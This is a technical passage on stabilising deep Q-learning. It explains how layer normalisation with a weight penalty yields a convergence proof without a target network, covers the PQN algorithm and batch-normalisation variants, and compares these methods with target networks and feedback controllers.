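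Normalisation does not make every dataset safe. Suppose two states have the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both lead to a state with the vector (0.707, 0.707), which the learner never trains on. All three vectors have length 1, and each transition passes the test alone. But their effects on the shared next value add up again, so with equal errors it moves 1.41 times as far as either estimate. If the two weights are equal and each state supplies half the data, the weights grow at a rate of 0.20 at γ = 0.99. Stopping this growth requires an opposing pull of at least 0.20, which a penalty on the weights can supply.

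### A proof that needs no target network

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) builds a general argument on this combination of normalisation and penalty. Its stability criterion requires v·Jv to be negative for every direction v, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the average update with respect to the weights. The average update then always has a component that points towards the solution, so sufficiently small steps bring the weights closer to it. In the original one-weight example, J is the number 1.02d − 0.04, and the criterion gives the same threshold as before.

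They split v·Jv into two parts. Write a for the change in the current value when the weights move along v, and b for the change in the next value. The off-policy part is

γ × average(ab) − average(a²)

With on-policy data, this part cannot be positive, as in the linear case, but with off-policy data b can be arbitrarily large compared with a. The other part is the average TD error multiplied by the curvature of the Q-function along v. It is zero for linear features but can be positive or negative in a neural network.

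Normalisation and the penalty are both needed, as a short calculation shows. For any a, the quantity γab − a² is at most γ²b²/4. If the features have length 1 and v changes only the output weights, b cannot exceed the length of v. At γ = 0.99, the off-policy part is then at most 0.245 times the squared length of v, whatever the data, and a penalty slightly stronger than 0.245 outweighs it. Without normalisation, b has no limit, so no fixed penalty is strong enough for every problem. For the weights before the normalisation layer, dividing by the length of the activation vector shrinks the gradients, more so as the network gets wider.

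On this basis, Gallici and colleagues prove that TD learning with layer normalisation and a weight penalty converges without a target network or a replay buffer, even on off-policy data. The proof's relevance to real training is limited because it assumes a fixed data distribution, a shrinking learning rate and weights that stay within a bounded region. The criterion also allows only one solution in that region. Like Zap's uniqueness condition, this almost never holds for a network with hidden units, so in practice the criterion can hold around a single solution but is unlikely to hold over the whole space of weights.

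The penalty also reintroduces the bias of the other regularised methods. For a single state with a feature of 1 and a reward of 1 per step, a penalty of 0.245 lowers the learned value from 100 to 3.9. This penalty is set for the worst case over any data, so a real network might need far less, but the bound doesn't show how much less.

### Tests of normalised Q-learning

Gallici and colleagues based an algorithm on this argument, the parallelised Q-network (PQN). It normalises the network, drops the target network and the large replay buffer, and trains on experience as it arrives from many copies of the environment. The whole program can run on one graphics processor. A conventional replay buffer would take up most of that processor's memory.

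PQN converged on Baird's example, where versions without regularisation did not. On Atari it was competitive with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and it ran up to 50 times faster than a traditional DQN. It was also competitive with PPO with a recurrent network in the open-ended game Craftax, and with the multi-agent method QMix in Smax, a team combat game.

The test on Baird's example is cleaner evidence about stability, because off-policy data cause the divergence there. In the games, PQN changed the data as well as the network. Fresh experience from the current policy is close to on-policy, which weakens the off-policy part of the deadly triad, and Gallici and colleagues credit parallel sampling with stabilising training. The speed-up is in running time and comes largely from the simpler program.

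Researchers long considered batch normalisation, a close relative of layer normalisation, unsuitable for Q-learning. It rescales each unit by its mean and spread over a batch of inputs, rather than over the units of a layer. At test time, and often in target networks, programs use stored averages of these statistics. These averages may fit the next states poorly because they come from other data. Gallici and colleagues examined both types and preferred layer normalisation.

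*On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the bad reputation of batch normalisation to this choice of statistics. In C51, a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average, using the current batch's statistics in the target network instead of stored ones reversed the damage and allowed stable training with up to 12 updates per step of experience. In PQN, changing how the network computed its statistics when acting and when bootstrapping had a similar effect. Over 26 Atari games and 400 million frames, the best batch-normalised version matched layer normalisation during training and finished with a higher overall score, so a sound stability argument for one kind of normalisation does not establish which kind plays best.

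Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) reviews its use in value learning and shows that it also rescales the gradients, so that in one regime training resembles momentum gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate. This rescaling would not stabilise the one-weight example, which diverges at every learning rate.

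### How they compare with explicit controllers

| Method | Convergence proved for | Moves the solution? | Main cost | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target network | Linear features, if projected value iteration passes the spectral test | No | Delay, a second set of weights | 57 Atari games |
| Layer normalisation with a weight penalty | Networks with bounded weights and a fixed data distribution | The penalty does | A few operations per layer | Atari, Craftax, multi-agent games |
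| Corrective rewards | The design model, not the real update | Yes, mainly by shortening the horizon | Kernel estimates, controller design, no random replay | CartPole, Acrobot, Mountain Car |
| PID control | Tables, for suitable gains | No | Several gains to tune | Small tables |
| Gradient TD | Linear features, fixed policy | No | A second learner | Atari |

The guarantees for target networks and normalisation cover different failures. A target network removes the failure caused by some weights learning faster than others, but it keeps the harmful generalisation that makes the one-weight example diverge. Normalisation limits that generalisation directly. The corrective rewards of Varga and colleagues can stabilise the same example, but only by shortening the horizon.

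Normalisation's clearest advantage is practical. It needs no second network or kernel estimate, and it works with both replayed and fresh data.

The tests differ even more in scale, and nobody appears to have compared a controller with a normalised network. A small experiment could make this comparison by adding layer normalisation to the 2,500-neuron network of Varga and colleagues, removing the controller, and running the same three tasks.

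Normalisation and a feedback controller could also work together. On CartPole, Θ₂ was measured at 0.8 to 1.2 times Θ₁, and the TD error can grow only when Θ₂ exceeds Θ₁. With normalised features, the output weights cannot push Θ₂ above Θ₁, because their share of Θ₂ never exceeds their share of Θ₁. The controller would then have to handle a narrower range of plants, most or all of them already stable, and could use smaller gains with less bias.
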